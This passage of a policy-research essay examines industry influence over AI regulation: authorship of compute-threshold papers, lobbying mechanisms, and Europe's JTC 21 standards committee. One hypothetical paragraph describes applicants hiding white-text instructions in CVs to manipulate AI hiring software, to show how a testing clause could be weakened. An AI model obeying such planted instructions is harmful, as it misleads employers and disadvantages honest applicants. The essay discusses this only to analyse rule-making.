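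Opponents also took their objections to institutions that the Joint Committee did not control. Minnesota tried to set stricter radiation limits than the commission's for a plant at Monticello, and lost in the courts. Opponents did better with the National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970. In *Calvert Cliffs* (1971), a federal appeals court ruled that the commission had not complied with the act and had to weigh environmental harm for itself when licensing reactors. By 1973 public anger had grown so much that the Joint Committee scheduled public hearings on reactor safety. Congress then broke up the commission and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975. In 1977 Congress abolished the Joint Committee and divided its jurisdiction among several other committees.

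The nuclear network had already broken up before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Baumgartner and Jones emphasise the change in how Americans saw nuclear power, from a source of almost free electricity in 1955 to a dangerous and somehow devious industry two decades later. They argue that a worse image and new decision-making bodies reinforce each other, because different institutions are receptive to different views of the same issue. But a bad image might not have been enough by itself. Critics also had scientists who could contest the commission's technical claims, a statute to rely on and a court that could order the commission to change its procedures.

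None of this proves that the nuclear network was captured. A critic would have to show that industry influence had made the safety rules weaker than the public interest required. The commission's duty to promote the industry it regulated is a reason to suspect this, but Congress assigned that duty openly.

### Who made the case for compute thresholds

Three papers that argue for using training compute in regulation give enough information about their authors to apply the tests roughly. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed safety standards, reporting to regulators and some form of enforcement, possibly including licences, for models with dangerous capabilities. It suggested identifying such models at first by whether their training compute exceeded some very large amount. The other two papers are by Sastry and colleagues and by Heim and Koessler. The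 table counts the affiliations the authors listed. GovAI is the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford.

| | Anderljung and colleagues | Sastry and colleagues | Heim and Koessler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 24 | 19 | 2 |
| Listed an AI developer | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Listed GovAI | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Also wrote another of the three papers | 6 | 7 | 1 |

The eight developer affiliations in 2023 were OpenAI (four), Google DeepMind (two), Microsoft and Cohere For AI, the research arm of the developer Cohere. In the 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, all five were OpenAI. Another 2023 author listed Harvard but had done the work as a contractor for OpenAI. Three of the six lead authors in 2023 and three of the eight primary authors in 2024 came from developers.

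The three papers have 38 different authors. Eleven listed a developer as an affiliation on at least one paper, and eight listed GovAI. Nobody listed both, so developers and a single institute account for half of the authors. The rest came from universities, a law firm, and other research groups and think tanks, such as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Center for a New American Security.

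Six people wrote both of the larger papers: Markus Anderljung, Shahar Avin, Miles Brundage, Gillian Hadfield, Cullen O'Keefe and Robert Trager. Another four of the 2024 paper's 19 authors appear in the 2023 paper's acknowledgements, so more than half had written or commented on the earlier work. Nobody wrote all three papers, but Lennart Heim, one of those four, comes closest. When he and Leonie Koessler reviewed the field, they called the literature on compute thresholds relatively scarce and cited four works that had proposed using compute in this way, three of which Heim had co-written and one of which he had commented on.

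These lists record only where people worked at the time, so they can't be used to count later government posts. At least one lead author, Jade Leung, did move into government. She was at OpenAI in 2023 and became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Safety Institute.

### What shared authorship can show

Co-authorship is good evidence that people were in contact and exchanged ideas. Repeated co-authorship, with the same arguments and vocabulary, suggests a common approach, and the affiliations show that developers could help form it. But some of these links may be weak. Anderljung and colleagues counted participation in a workshop on a draft among their listed authors' contributions, and they warn that being listed does not mean endorsing every claim. Sastry and colleagues say that their authors differ considerably over which of the mechanisms they describe would be desirable.

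Shared authorship is much weaker evidence of who controlled a rule. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that their definition was too imprecise for regulation and that it was not their role to set its exact scope. Officials had to do that. An author list does not show whom they consulted, what other options they had or why they chose a particular number. It also omits influence that produces no paper, such as a phone call from a company's lobbyist.

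*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) gives an insider's account of the connection, since Haydn Belfield was a primary author of the paper by Sastry and colleagues. He cites Anderljung and colleagues and Heim and Koessler for the idea of tying extra scrutiny to training compute, and writes that the American executive order, the EU's AI Act and a draft Chinese law have all adopted it. This makes some influence plausible, but Belfield also says that governments' own fears about national security drove the new rules. Only one of the three papers, from July 2023, came out before the executive order that October. The other two can't have prompted the order, although their authors may have discussed the same ideas with officials earlier.

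Haas and his co-authors looked for stronger evidence in their own cases by comparing policymakers' beliefs and behaviour over time, and by comparing countries with and without an active expert community. A similar study of compute thresholds would need records of what officials thought before they met these researchers, and drafts that show when the number entered the text.

### Applying the tests to compute governance

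The group is small, at 38 authors, and some of them wrote more than one of the papers. But turnover was considerable. Eighteen of the 24 authors from 2023 wrote neither of the later papers, and the paper by Sastry and colleagues had 19 authors, 13 of them new. The papers span little more than a year, which is too short to tell whether a stable core will remain.

The authors share the assumptions that more training compute tends to produce more capable models, that capable models may be dangerous, and that governments can measure compute. They are also concerned for public safety and want to bring large training runs to regulators' attention, so they fit Haas's definition of an epistemic community fairly well. Their agreement has limits, though. Sara Hooker co-wrote the 2023 paper, and Heim and Koessler set out to answer her doubts about compute as a measure of risk.

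The authors certainly exchanged resources. Developers had direct knowledge of how companies train models, while research institutes had people with time to work on policy. But the papers give no sign that officials traded anything with either group, so the exchange was not a triangle. The papers also don't show that the group controlled access. Hooker could publish her criticism, and the authors could not stop officials from reading it. But an official who wanted a worked-out proposal in 2023 would have found few alternatives, so this group's ideas had an advantage even though the group excluded nobody.

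The new US administration revoked the executive order in January 2025, which a policy community with firm control of the subject might have prevented. The European threshold survived because it was in a statute that an American president could not revoke. On this evidence, the group that wrote the papers was an epistemic community that included employees of companies its proposals would regulate. Haas's definition allows such members, but their presence makes it harder to separate what the group knew from what some members' employers wanted. The papers alone don't establish that the group was a policy community, which would require evidence about the officials involved. The wider network around the executive order included such officials and needs to be examined separately.

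### Network analysis on a larger scale

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. They defined safety as work on keeping powerful systems under control, and ethics as work on matters such as fairness and accountability. They then linked coauthors, leaving out anyone with only one paper, which reduced the number of authors from 20,690 to 4,564.

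Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations in AI safety and ethics research were between people in the same field. They shuffled the labels and rewired the links at random to check whether the network's shape explained this, and the result remained statistically significant. The connections between the two fields depended on a few people. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within the same field rose to 90.7 per cent. Five per cent of papers supplied more than 85 per cent of the connections between safety and ethics.

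The separation is less clean than the main figure suggests. About half of the authors in the network (2,328) had used keywords from both fields. The study also leaves out preprints and white papers, through which much of the work on compute governance circulated. Still, the study gives officials a reason to ask whom they have not heard from. If they consult several safety researchers who often write together, they may hear much the same view several times and mistake it for independent agreement.

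Roytburg and Miller studied researchers, few of whom write rules. *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025) is even less relevant, since it maps keywords that appear together in scholarly articles on AI governance rather than connections between people. Mapping the rule-makers would require committee rosters, meeting logs, comments on drafts and job histories. American dockets contain some of this information, but JTC 21's confidentiality rules keep much of it from outsiders.

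## How insiders influence technical rules

Showing how a participant changed an AI rule requires tracing a resource they have, such as data, money or spare staff time, to particular words in the text. Even a complete map of the people who write the rules would not show this. Companies can use such resources to influence the text, but so can a foundation that pays for research or a ministry that sends a committee its own draft. Large developers have more of most of these resources than anyone else.

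### Before there is a draft

A company with early access to officials can suggest which problem they should address. Officials then ask for a rule on that problem, and everyone else comments on a draft that leaves other problems out. The policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed gave several examples of this agenda-setting. Companies hold workshops for officials on which AI risks matter most. They also urge governments to regulate particular uses of AI instead of general-purpose models, which would shift duties from the companies that build models to those that deploy them. When a developer publishes its own safety policy, as Anthropic did in 2023, officials may start from that policy because it already exists. One interviewee thought the biggest channel of influence was the appearance of consensus among companies, because governments often defer to it. A trade association can create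 that appearance even if a few large members decided its position.

Funding research takes longer to affect rules. A company gives a university laboratory money or computing power, and the laboratory studies questions that suit the company's equipment and interests. Years later, someone drafting a rule finds many papers on one approach and few on another. This can happen without anyone falsifying a result or changing their mind. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can support people who already agree with them. Others mentioned seats on advisory boards, endowed professorships and money to release academics from teaching. Officials then hear more from these academics than from equally sincere ones without a sponsor.

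A company can also supply the metric. For example, a committee deciding when an image generator is fair might adopt a developer's existing measure of how varied the people in its images are, because the software and scores are already available. Members would then spend their time debating the pass mark and overlook harms that the score doesn't capture, such as lost work for illustrators. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that companies often treat demographic diversity in generated text and images as the "holy grail" of AI ethics, though it covers only a small fraction of the problems.

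### While the committee is drafting

Busy committee members are usually grateful to anyone who writes the first draft of a rule. A company can do this by sparing an engineer for a month or turning an internal procedure into clauses. Other members then object to whatever troubles them most and let the rest stand, including definitions and exceptions that may turn out to matter a great deal. The former staffer suggested that a large company might want to write the draft because a rule that codifies what it already does spares it new costs while its competitors have to catch up.

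Outsiders can sometimes see when American agencies borrow wording from public comments on their rules. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, collected 42.3 million comments from 2016 to 2026 and used language models to match claims in them to provisions in federal rules. Agencies took wording directly from 10.8 per cent of the comments matched to provisions they had modified, and from 26 per cent of those matched to provisions they had added after the proposal. These numbers are approximate, since a manual check of 70 cases confirmed only 80 per cent of the model's labels for direct borrowing. They cover rules on every subject and commenters of every kind, so they show that supplying text can influence a rule, but not that it works best for companies.

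Companies choose which facts to share, so a drafter may have only a favourable figure for how often a safeguard fails, and will write a requirement to fit it. Developers also control access to their models, which limits what outside testers can learn. Interviewees said that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. A former staffer compared debating technical details with companies to debating the military about its own statistics, because the other side knows far more and can always produce new numbers.

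Committees with little expertise of their own are especially open to influence by insiders. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) warns that most members of SC 42, the international AI standards committee, lack deep technical knowledge of AI and that this could lead to industry capture. It suggests that government AI safety institutes become the committee's main advisers on AI.

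### Keeping people in the room

A standard can take years to write, and a large company can pay the same expert to attend throughout, while a charity may run out of money after the first few meetings. If a disputed clause comes up again, the company's expert remembers the earlier compromise, but the person who insisted on it may have left. According to *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025), large multinationals with teams of standards experts account for most of the participation, while experts from NGOs, small firms and universities struggle to keep contributing. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likewise found that the vast majority of stakeholders in European AI standardisation represented the AI industry. Companies can also send consultants, so an attendance list may not show who is paying.

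Companies can also lend people to governments. A company may pay for an engineer if an office needs one but has no budget for the post. The engineer tells colleagues which proposals are workable, and some never reach a draft. Secondments to Washington agencies can have the same effect. The former staffer thought extra technical expertise sometimes made congressional offices less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. That might be because those proposals were bad, or because the experts came from industry.

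Hiring officials gives a company someone who knows what the drafters meant and where they might compromise. Two interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who joined the AI developer Mistral and then lobbied for an EU AI Act provision that would exempt the company from some requirements. The prospect of such a job might also make officials more accommodating while still in government, but this is much harder to document.

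### What policy experts told Wei and colleagues

Wei and colleagues studied which kinds of influence the AI industry was using in American policy. In January and February 2024, Kevin Wei held 17 online interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each. The team found interviewees through their jobs at relevant institutions, published lists of AI policy experts, Google searches and referrals, and deliberately invited people with different political views. Two interviews were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and other researchers, six with people in American civil society, and four with people at think tanks or similar groups in the EU and Britain. The team did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time.

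Wei asked interviewees about the goals of regulation and what companies wanted, then showed them a list of possible mechanisms and asked which were most relevant. Two co-authors coded the transcripts independently. The table counts interviews rather than people because one interview was with a group.

| Mechanism | What companies do | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer debate towards some problems and approaches | 15 |
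| Advocacy | Lobby officials, meet them privately or host events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence researchers, who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or share it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' regard for experts and executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence journalists or what they publish | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Fund campaigns or give officials benefits | 4 |
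| Procedural obstruction | Deliberately slow down a committee or agency | 1 |
| Information overload | Send more material than officials can assess | 1 |
| Private threats | Threaten lawsuits or bad publicity | 0 |

Five more mechanisms each came up in three to six interviews: the revolving door between government and industry, shared group identity, personal networks, public relations, and the capture of private regulators such as auditors and standards bodies.

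Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none at all, with exemptions for particular companies or the industry left to regulate itself. One interviewee pointed to attempts to weaken the EU AI Act by widening its open-source exemption and raising its compute thresholds. Some also feared poor enforcement. Grantmakers at a foundation said that technology companies had broken some existing rules for as long as ten years because enforcement staff didn't understand what was happening.

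Companies using regulation to hold back competitors, the central outcome in Stigler's theory, came up in only three interviews. A think-tank executive doubted that companies had this goal yet, because AI developers had not yet made their products commercially successful, though that reason may have weakened since. An economist thought that regulatory barriers made little difference when a training run cost a billion dollars. No interviewee believed that companies were trying to capture the design of regulatory institutions. Most did not think American AI policy had been captured, but many were concerned about how much influence the industry had.

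The counts record experts' perceptions and do not measure effects. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews and information overload in one, which does not mean agenda-setting is 15 times as powerful. Showing people a list may have prompted some answers. Visibility probably also affected the counts, since anyone who follows AI policy can see companies promote an idea, but only people at a standards meeting can see someone stall it. The sample was small and not random, and company employees might have described these practices differently.

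### What 100 news articles contained

Birhane and colleagues looked for industry influence in news reports. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss the reports, and the team combined their notes with earlier research to identify 27 mechanisms of influence. These fall into five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting roles, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence on knowledge and public debate.

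The team first tried out the list on 25 articles, drawn at random from 100 that researchers had shared in a private forum. To find another 75 articles, it searched Google News for AI policy coverage from the periods around the AI Act negotiations and the summits, and got 24,629 results. The team kept only articles from Reuters, which it considered the most reliable source, and filtered the headlines by keyword. From the remaining 683 articles, it selected 181 by hand and then sampled 75.

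Two team members coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and agreed on none for the remaining 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any label they could not agree on. The final labels are therefore joint judgements, and another team might well have chosen different ones.

Influence on knowledge and debate was the most common category, followed by evasion of the law. The coders found companies disregarding existing laws in 17 per cent of articles and misinterpreting them in 14 per cent. The most frequent argument against regulation, that it stifles innovation, appeared in 16 per cent.

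Some of the results depended heavily on who had chosen the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the researchers' forum but only 3 per cent of those from Reuters. For the revolving door, the figures were 24 and 5 per cent. Two mechanisms closely related to technical rules, standard-setting by industry consortia and direct involvement in rule-making, were not among the ten most frequent. They may be rare, or they may go unreported.

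A news sample also can't show whether a tactic changed a rule, and Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish causal effects.

### How one clause might change

Neither study follows a single clause from one draft to the next, so the following example is hypothetical. A committee drafts a security standard for high-risk AI systems that requires "testing against representative attacks". After a round of comments, the clause instead requires "testing as appropriate to the provider's assessment".

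Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications, and some applicants hide instructions to the software in their CVs, in white text that a human reader won't notice. Under the first wording, the company would have to test for this trick if it was a common attack on such software, and an inspector could object if the company hadn't. Under the second, the company could write in its assessment that few applicants will try the trick, and skip the test. The inspector would then have to challenge the assessment. If the Commission had cited the standard, the company would also benefit from the presumption of conformity.

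A change that lets providers choose their own tests could easily pass as technical editing. An expert who works for a provider submits it as a wording comment, on a sheet with 300 others, and gives three accurate reasons: the draft does not define "representative", attacks differ between products, and other clauses already use "as appropriate". The chair has an afternoon to get through the sheet and accepts the wording comments as a batch. The committee never discusses whether providers should have this choice, because nobody has pointed out that the edit gives it to them.

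The committee could have made the clause clearer without leaving that choice to providers. For instance, it could have defined representative attacks as those researchers had documented against similar systems in the past two years, plus any others that the provider's own assessment identified. If the expert opposed this definition without a good reason, vagueness was probably not the expert's main concern.

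Commission officials might catch the problem later, since they check whether a standard leaves room for arbitrary choices. But anyone who reads only the final text will see a vague clause and won't know that it replaced a firmer one. Tracing the change would take dated drafts and a comment sheet that records who proposed the new words, why, and what the committee decided. In a European committee, the comment might carry only a country's name, so an outsider would also need the records of that country's mirror committee and a declaration of who employed or paid the expert. Outsiders cannot see JTC 21's working documents. In an American rulemaking, the matching method of Spangher and colleagues might find the request in the public docket, unless the company had made it privately before the agency published its proposal.

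### When insiders simply know more

Knowing who wrote the words does not explain why the committee accepted them. The expert may simply have been right, for example that any required list of known attacks would go out of date within months and leave companies less time to look for new ones. Officials often want this kind of technical knowledge. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

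Tran and colleagues also examined who supplies evidence about AI. They extracted the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal dockets, which included requests for information as well as proposed rules. After accounting for comment length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. They found little support for the idea that companies use public comments alone to overwhelm regulators with technical information.

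This finding counts against the claim that officials follow companies because companies bring the best evidence, but it doesn't refute it. Citations are a rough measure of knowledge, since an engineer can explain why a training run failed without citing anything, and may do so in a private meeting. The study also measured what commenters supplied, not whose proposals agencies adopted. Agencies' citations to comments are a poor guide to adoption. In a study of 854 federal rules that Tran and colleagues describe, about two-thirds of these citations came with no change to the binding text.

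Evidence about which proposals succeed would help distinguish the two explanations. If officials follow the better information, they should accept a well-supported proposal from a consumer group about as often as one from a developer. They should also use companies' information when it leads to a stricter rule. If access or status matters more, companies' proposals should succeed even when the evidence for them is weak, and the changes officials accept should mostly reduce companies' costs.

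With a full set of drafts and comments, researchers could test whether company proposals succeed only because they contain better information. They could remove the names from each proposed change and ask independent engineers to rate how accurate it was and whether it would improve the rule. If company proposals succeeded more often than equally rated proposals from others, something besides information was probably helping them. That would be evidence of insider influence, but it would suggest capture only if the accepted changes also harmed the public. If company proposals did no better than others of equal quality, it would be more likely that information explained their success. Some doubt would remain, because a company that had withheld an important result from officials would have withheld it from the engineers too.

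## The European committee on AI standards

JTC 21 has about 200 experts, and no public list shows who employs them. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it has no such list either. Commission officials can log in to the committee's online platform, but it shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. Two attempts to work out how much of the committee comes from industry produced results that look contradictory.

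### Two counts of the members

The first count comes from *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. Its researchers found 143 people, most by searching LinkedIn for mentions of JTC 21 and a few from other websites. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks and 13 from civil society. The remaining 29 fell into none of these groups.

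The second count comes from a questionnaire that the committee's own task group on inclusiveness sent to members in March 2025. The Commission cited the results in its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, saying that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. About a year earlier, the Commission had acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still in the majority.

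Both counts are incomplete. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the task group and runs its newsletter. According to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), 146 of the 195 eligible people answered the questionnaire, and the editors cannot guarantee that the respondents were representative. Corporate Europe Observatory could not confirm that everyone on its list was a member, and it missed members who don't mention the committee online.

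Both results could still be correct. More than half of 146 is at least 74 people, and adding the 78 people from corporations and consultancies in the other count gives 152, well below 195. Each count may have missed more people from the other side. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that self-reporting was biased, but a consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has an obvious reason to advertise a seat on JTC 21 that a civil servant lacks. The questionnaire may have been biased the other way if people who care about inclusiveness were more willing to answer questions about it.

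How consultants are counted matters even more. Corporate employees alone are only 38 per cent of the people Corporate Europe Observatory found, so its finding of an industry majority depends on counting consultants as industry. That may be fair, since companies are probably their main clients, but consultants do not have to declare publicly whom they represent. The Commission doesn't explain who counts as "independent". A self-employed adviser whose largest client is a software company might tick "independent" in the questionnaire and appear as a consultant in Corporate Europe Observatory's count.

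Even a complete and honest list of members' employers would not show who does the work. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that such a committee may have dozens of members on paper, but about 20 follow the work and at most five write the standards. A balanced membership list would understate industry's role if those five came from companies, or overstate it if most of the company experts rarely attended.

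The national bodies vote on finished drafts, so the composition of their mirror committees matters at least as much. Corporate Europe Observatory examined three committees that publish their member lists. In France, industry held more than half of the seats, academics and researchers 18 per cent, and civil society 4 per cent. In Britain, which still takes part in European standard-setting after Brexit, industry also held more than half, and only two of the 89 members came from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 members came from industry. These figures are more reliable than the LinkedIn count because they come from published lists, though the three countries may not be typical of the more than 20 involved.

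### What it takes to have a say

Large companies can take part in more places than anyone else, because a company with offices in several countries can join each country's standards body and send someone to each mirror committee. Camille Dornier, who used to follow JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, recalled experts from one company defending comments that a colleague had made on behalf of another country. An anonymous expert described people from seven countries raising their hands to say much the same thing, and they all turned out to have the same line manager. Several interviewees said that a company can pay a consultant to join in countries where it has no office. Participants in a JTC 21 meeting hear only a speaker's name and country, so they may mistake one company's view for agreement across Europe.

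These accounts come from interviews with just over ten people chosen by a group critical of the industry, and outsiders cannot check the anonymous ones. But Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 at the time, agreed on the record that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit participants, even when the non-profits mobilise everything they can. He also said that many stakeholders prefer standards that describe best practice to standards with enforceable requirements.

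Corporate Europe Observatory found that Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. One was Ireland's. In February 2024, the Irish standards body and Microsoft hosted a JTC 21 plenary in the company's Dublin office, and Amazon sponsored the plenary in Turin that November. The head of a delegation must present the position its national committee has agreed, so Microsoft could not simply cast three countries' votes. But the head can still influence how the committee reaches that position and how firmly the delegation defends it. One expert said that a country can abstain in a way that encourages everyone else to object.

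Four organisations have a right to take part on behalf of groups that industry might overlook. They are ETUC for workers, ANEC for consumers, ECOS for the environment and Small Business Standards (SBS) for small firms. They can join technical debates and comment on drafts but cannot vote. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Smith counts 17 organisations with partner or liaison status, including Equinet, a network of equality bodies.

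The EU pays much of the four organisations' costs. On average it gives ETUC €366,000 a year, ECOS €833,000, ANEC €1.37 million and SBS €1.65 million, but this money has to cover standards in every field, from toys to machinery. The Commission says that EU funding mostly offsets what these organisations spend on standardisation, but admits that long procedures, the cost of taking part and a lack of skills still hold them back. ANEC has experts in all five of JTC 21's working groups, whereas ECOS seems mainly to monitor the work. Smaller organisations find it even harder to take part. A source at one non-profit waited nine months for access to the documents.

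Civil society experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that they make a difference in the working groups, where members look for consensus and a well-prepared objection can change a text. They have less influence once a draft goes to the national bodies for a vote. Dornier thought it was too early to say whether the wider participation had achieved anything, because the votes had not yet taken place.

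The lack of a vote matters more for AI than for most products. Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell of the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, observed that the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has pointed out that some of the Act's requirements are ambiguous. For example, providers must reduce the risk to people's rights to an "acceptable" level. An engineer can measure how often a recruitment system rejects qualified women, but technical expertise doesn't determine what rate is acceptable, so company experts have no better claim to decide that than a trade union does.

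### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

Large technology companies lost an argument in JTC 21 about quality management, which suggests that they do not control the committee. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation, came out in 2023, when JTC 21 had no quality-management standard of its own. An expert who worked on both the international and the European committees recalled "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use it for Article 17 of the AI Act. A multinational would rather run one management system worldwide than build another for Europe. The companies were well placed to succeed because a Microsoft employee had edited the ISO text and was JTC 21's editor for the same subject, and because agreements between the European and international bodies give priority to international standards that meet European needs.

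The ISO text did not meet the Act's requirements. Hallensleben explained that it deals with an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act deals with products. It also defines risk in terms of the organisation's own objectives. A company that sells exam-marking software could therefore weigh the harm from biased marks against the sales it would lose by fixing the problem, but the Act covers the risk to students.

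ISO/IEC 42001 also had gaps in its coverage. In a comparison for a webinar, BSI (2026), the British standards body, found nothing in the standard about reporting serious incidents, communicating with authorities or planning a conformity assessment, the procedure a provider uses to show that its system meets the law. The standard does have controls for managing data, but each company can choose which of them to apply.

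JTC 21 eventually agreed to write its own standard, going through the ISO text line by line and keeping what it could. The Commission separately concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for Article 17. CEN and CENELEC have since held a separate enquiry on the ISO text, aiming to adopt it as an ordinary European standard. Companies could then use it, but it would not give them a presumption of conformity with the Act.

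The companies that wanted ISO/IEC 42001 lost on a point they cared about, which is strong evidence that they can't dictate the result. But according to Corporate Europe Observatory, the dispute delayed work on quality management for more than a year, and some of the people it interviewed suspected that large companies had wanted the delay, though none offered proof. The Commission has blamed the delays in JTC 21 largely on a shortage of technical expertise, which seems at least as likely an explanation.

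Whatever the cause, late standards helped companies that were in no hurry for the law to apply. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the duties on high-risk systems, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), to allow time to put harmonised standards and other support in place. Small firms may have gained less from the extra time, since many were waiting for the standards to find out what they had to do.

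Companies can also influence European standards by writing the international ones first. At the end of 2023, 35 per cent of CEN's standards and 81 per cent of CENELEC's were direct adoptions of international texts. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than a third of the standards then under development in JTC 21 closely resembled ISO/IEC ones. It could identify an editor for seven of the international texts, and six of the seven editors represented companies. Consumer and union bodies that sit on JTC 21 have no automatic right to a seat on the international committee. One of the standards meant to support the AI Act, on the logs that a system keeps of its own operation, is still an ISO-led project.

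### What the Commission checks

Commission officials are observers in JTC 21, but they take an active part in its work. Five of the seven registered officials work in the AI Office unit that supervises how the Act is carried out, and they attend plenaries, working groups and task groups. They also warn the experts when a draft is likely to be rejected. In late 2025, for example, the Commission reviewed the cybersecurity draft and listed improvements the draft would need before it could support a presumption of conformity. The drafting team then rewrote the document extensively.

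Such checks make it harder for a company to slip in a clause that contradicts the Act. They offer less protection when several texts would be lawful and one suits the industry, because the Commission leaves that choice to the committee. Officials also have trouble seeing who made the choice. CEN and CENELEC must report to the Commission every six months on how they have helped different groups take part, but the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no official statistics on industry's share and no documents showing who employs the experts.

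A small-business representative from SBS chairs Working Group 2, which handles risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The post matters because the chair, called the convenor, judges whether the group has reached consensus. SBS's position is better evidence against control by the largest companies than against control by industry as a whole, because small AI firms must also obey the Act and may want cheap and flexible requirements as much as Microsoft does.

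### The shortcut of October 2025

By the autumn of 2025 the standards were badly late, and the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all their committees, intervened twice. On 30 September they stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects not directly linked to the Commission's request until the public enquiry on the requested standards was over. Two weeks later they adopted the emergency package, which gave the six most delayed drafts to a small drafting group and allowed standards to skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry.

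The people in charge of several standards publicly objected to handing the drafts to handpicked experts. According to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025), they wrote to CEN and CENELEC on 23 October or shortly before. They argued that the move broke the organisations' internal rules and the basic principles of standardisation, and asked them to restore the consensus process.

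CEN-CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that it had consulted the bodies representing workers, consumers, small firms and the environment before adopting them. The working groups could still comment on each draft before the public enquiry, and if a standard skipped the formal vote, JTC 21 would start on a new version immediately after publishing it. The Commission backed the boards at JTC 21's November plenary in Copenhagen, as ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported.

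Both sides had valid arguments. The boards kept the public enquiry, in which national bodies can still reject a draft, but commenting on a nearly finished text gives a working group less influence than writing it. Restricting the drafting to people who were already active also favours those who had the resources to take part, and the interviews suggest that large companies can spare those resources most easily.

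Skipping the formal vote also gives national bodies less influence over a draft. Suppose Denmark likes a draft but wants a stricter clause on testing. Under the normal procedure, it can vote yes in the enquiry, ask for the change, and vote no in the formal vote if the committee refuses. Under the shortcut, its yes in the enquiry may be final. A national body that cares about the clause then has a reason to vote no in the enquiry, which could slow the process that the boards wanted to speed up.

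The committee's leaders softened the plan in practice. ETUC reported in November that the chair, working-group convenors and project leaders had prepared an implementation plan that took the experts' concerns into account.

The boards' announcement did not name the six drafts, so the table gives the last positions that ETUC reported for the main standards supporting the Act, as they stood between December 2025 and February 2026.

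| Standard | Position |
|---|---|
| Quality management (prEN 18286) | Failed its public enquiry in January; the working group was dealing with the comments |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Finished in December and sent to the Commission for a check before the enquiry |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1) | Sent to the Commission after the working group met in January |
| Accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2) | About to go to the Commission |
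| Bias (prEN 18283) and data sets (prEN 18284) | Still under revision; due to reach the Commission by mid-June |
| Cybersecurity | Under extensive redrafting after the Commission's review |
| Conformity assessment | New editorial push in late 2025; enquiry planned for February |
| AI system logging (ISO/IEC 24970) | Out for enquiry until 10 February under ISO's lead |

Several of these drafts still went through the ordinary comment process, in which an editor proposes an answer to each comment and experts who disagree can ask the working group to reconsider. The risk-management draft drew more than 400 such requests. The working group on trustworthiness held meetings in January to go through the requests on both of its drafts. If these drafts were among the six, the small drafting group did not shut out the other experts as completely as its critics had feared.

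### EN 18286 and the failed enquiry

EN 18286, the quality-management standard, nearly didn't get through. Working Group 2 agreed on the draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, the day the boards began the meeting that produced the emergency package. The draft failed at the enquiry, which closed in January 2026, because too few national bodies voted in favour and those that did represented too small a share of the population under CEN and CENELEC's weighting. The enquiry also received 1,288 comments.

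Every expert in the working group had accepted the draft, but it failed when the countries that appoint those experts voted on it. The national bodies used their power to refuse, which is evidence against the view that the experts are a closed circle whose texts pass automatically. It's less clear whose interests the national bodies were defending, because ETUC did not report which countries voted against the draft or why. Some may have wanted stricter requirements, and others a text closer to ISO/IEC 42001.

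The revision was quick. The project editor drafted answers to all 1,288 comments, and the working group scheduled five days in London in early March to hear requests for reconsideration. The formal vote closed in June, and, according to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July.

Under this procedure, the editor's answer stands unless someone asks the group to reconsider it. Participants who wanted to check the answers had to read more than a thousand of them in a few weeks, which is much easier for a company with a standards department than for a charity. The editor was a Microsoft employee at the time of Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation, though that may have changed since.

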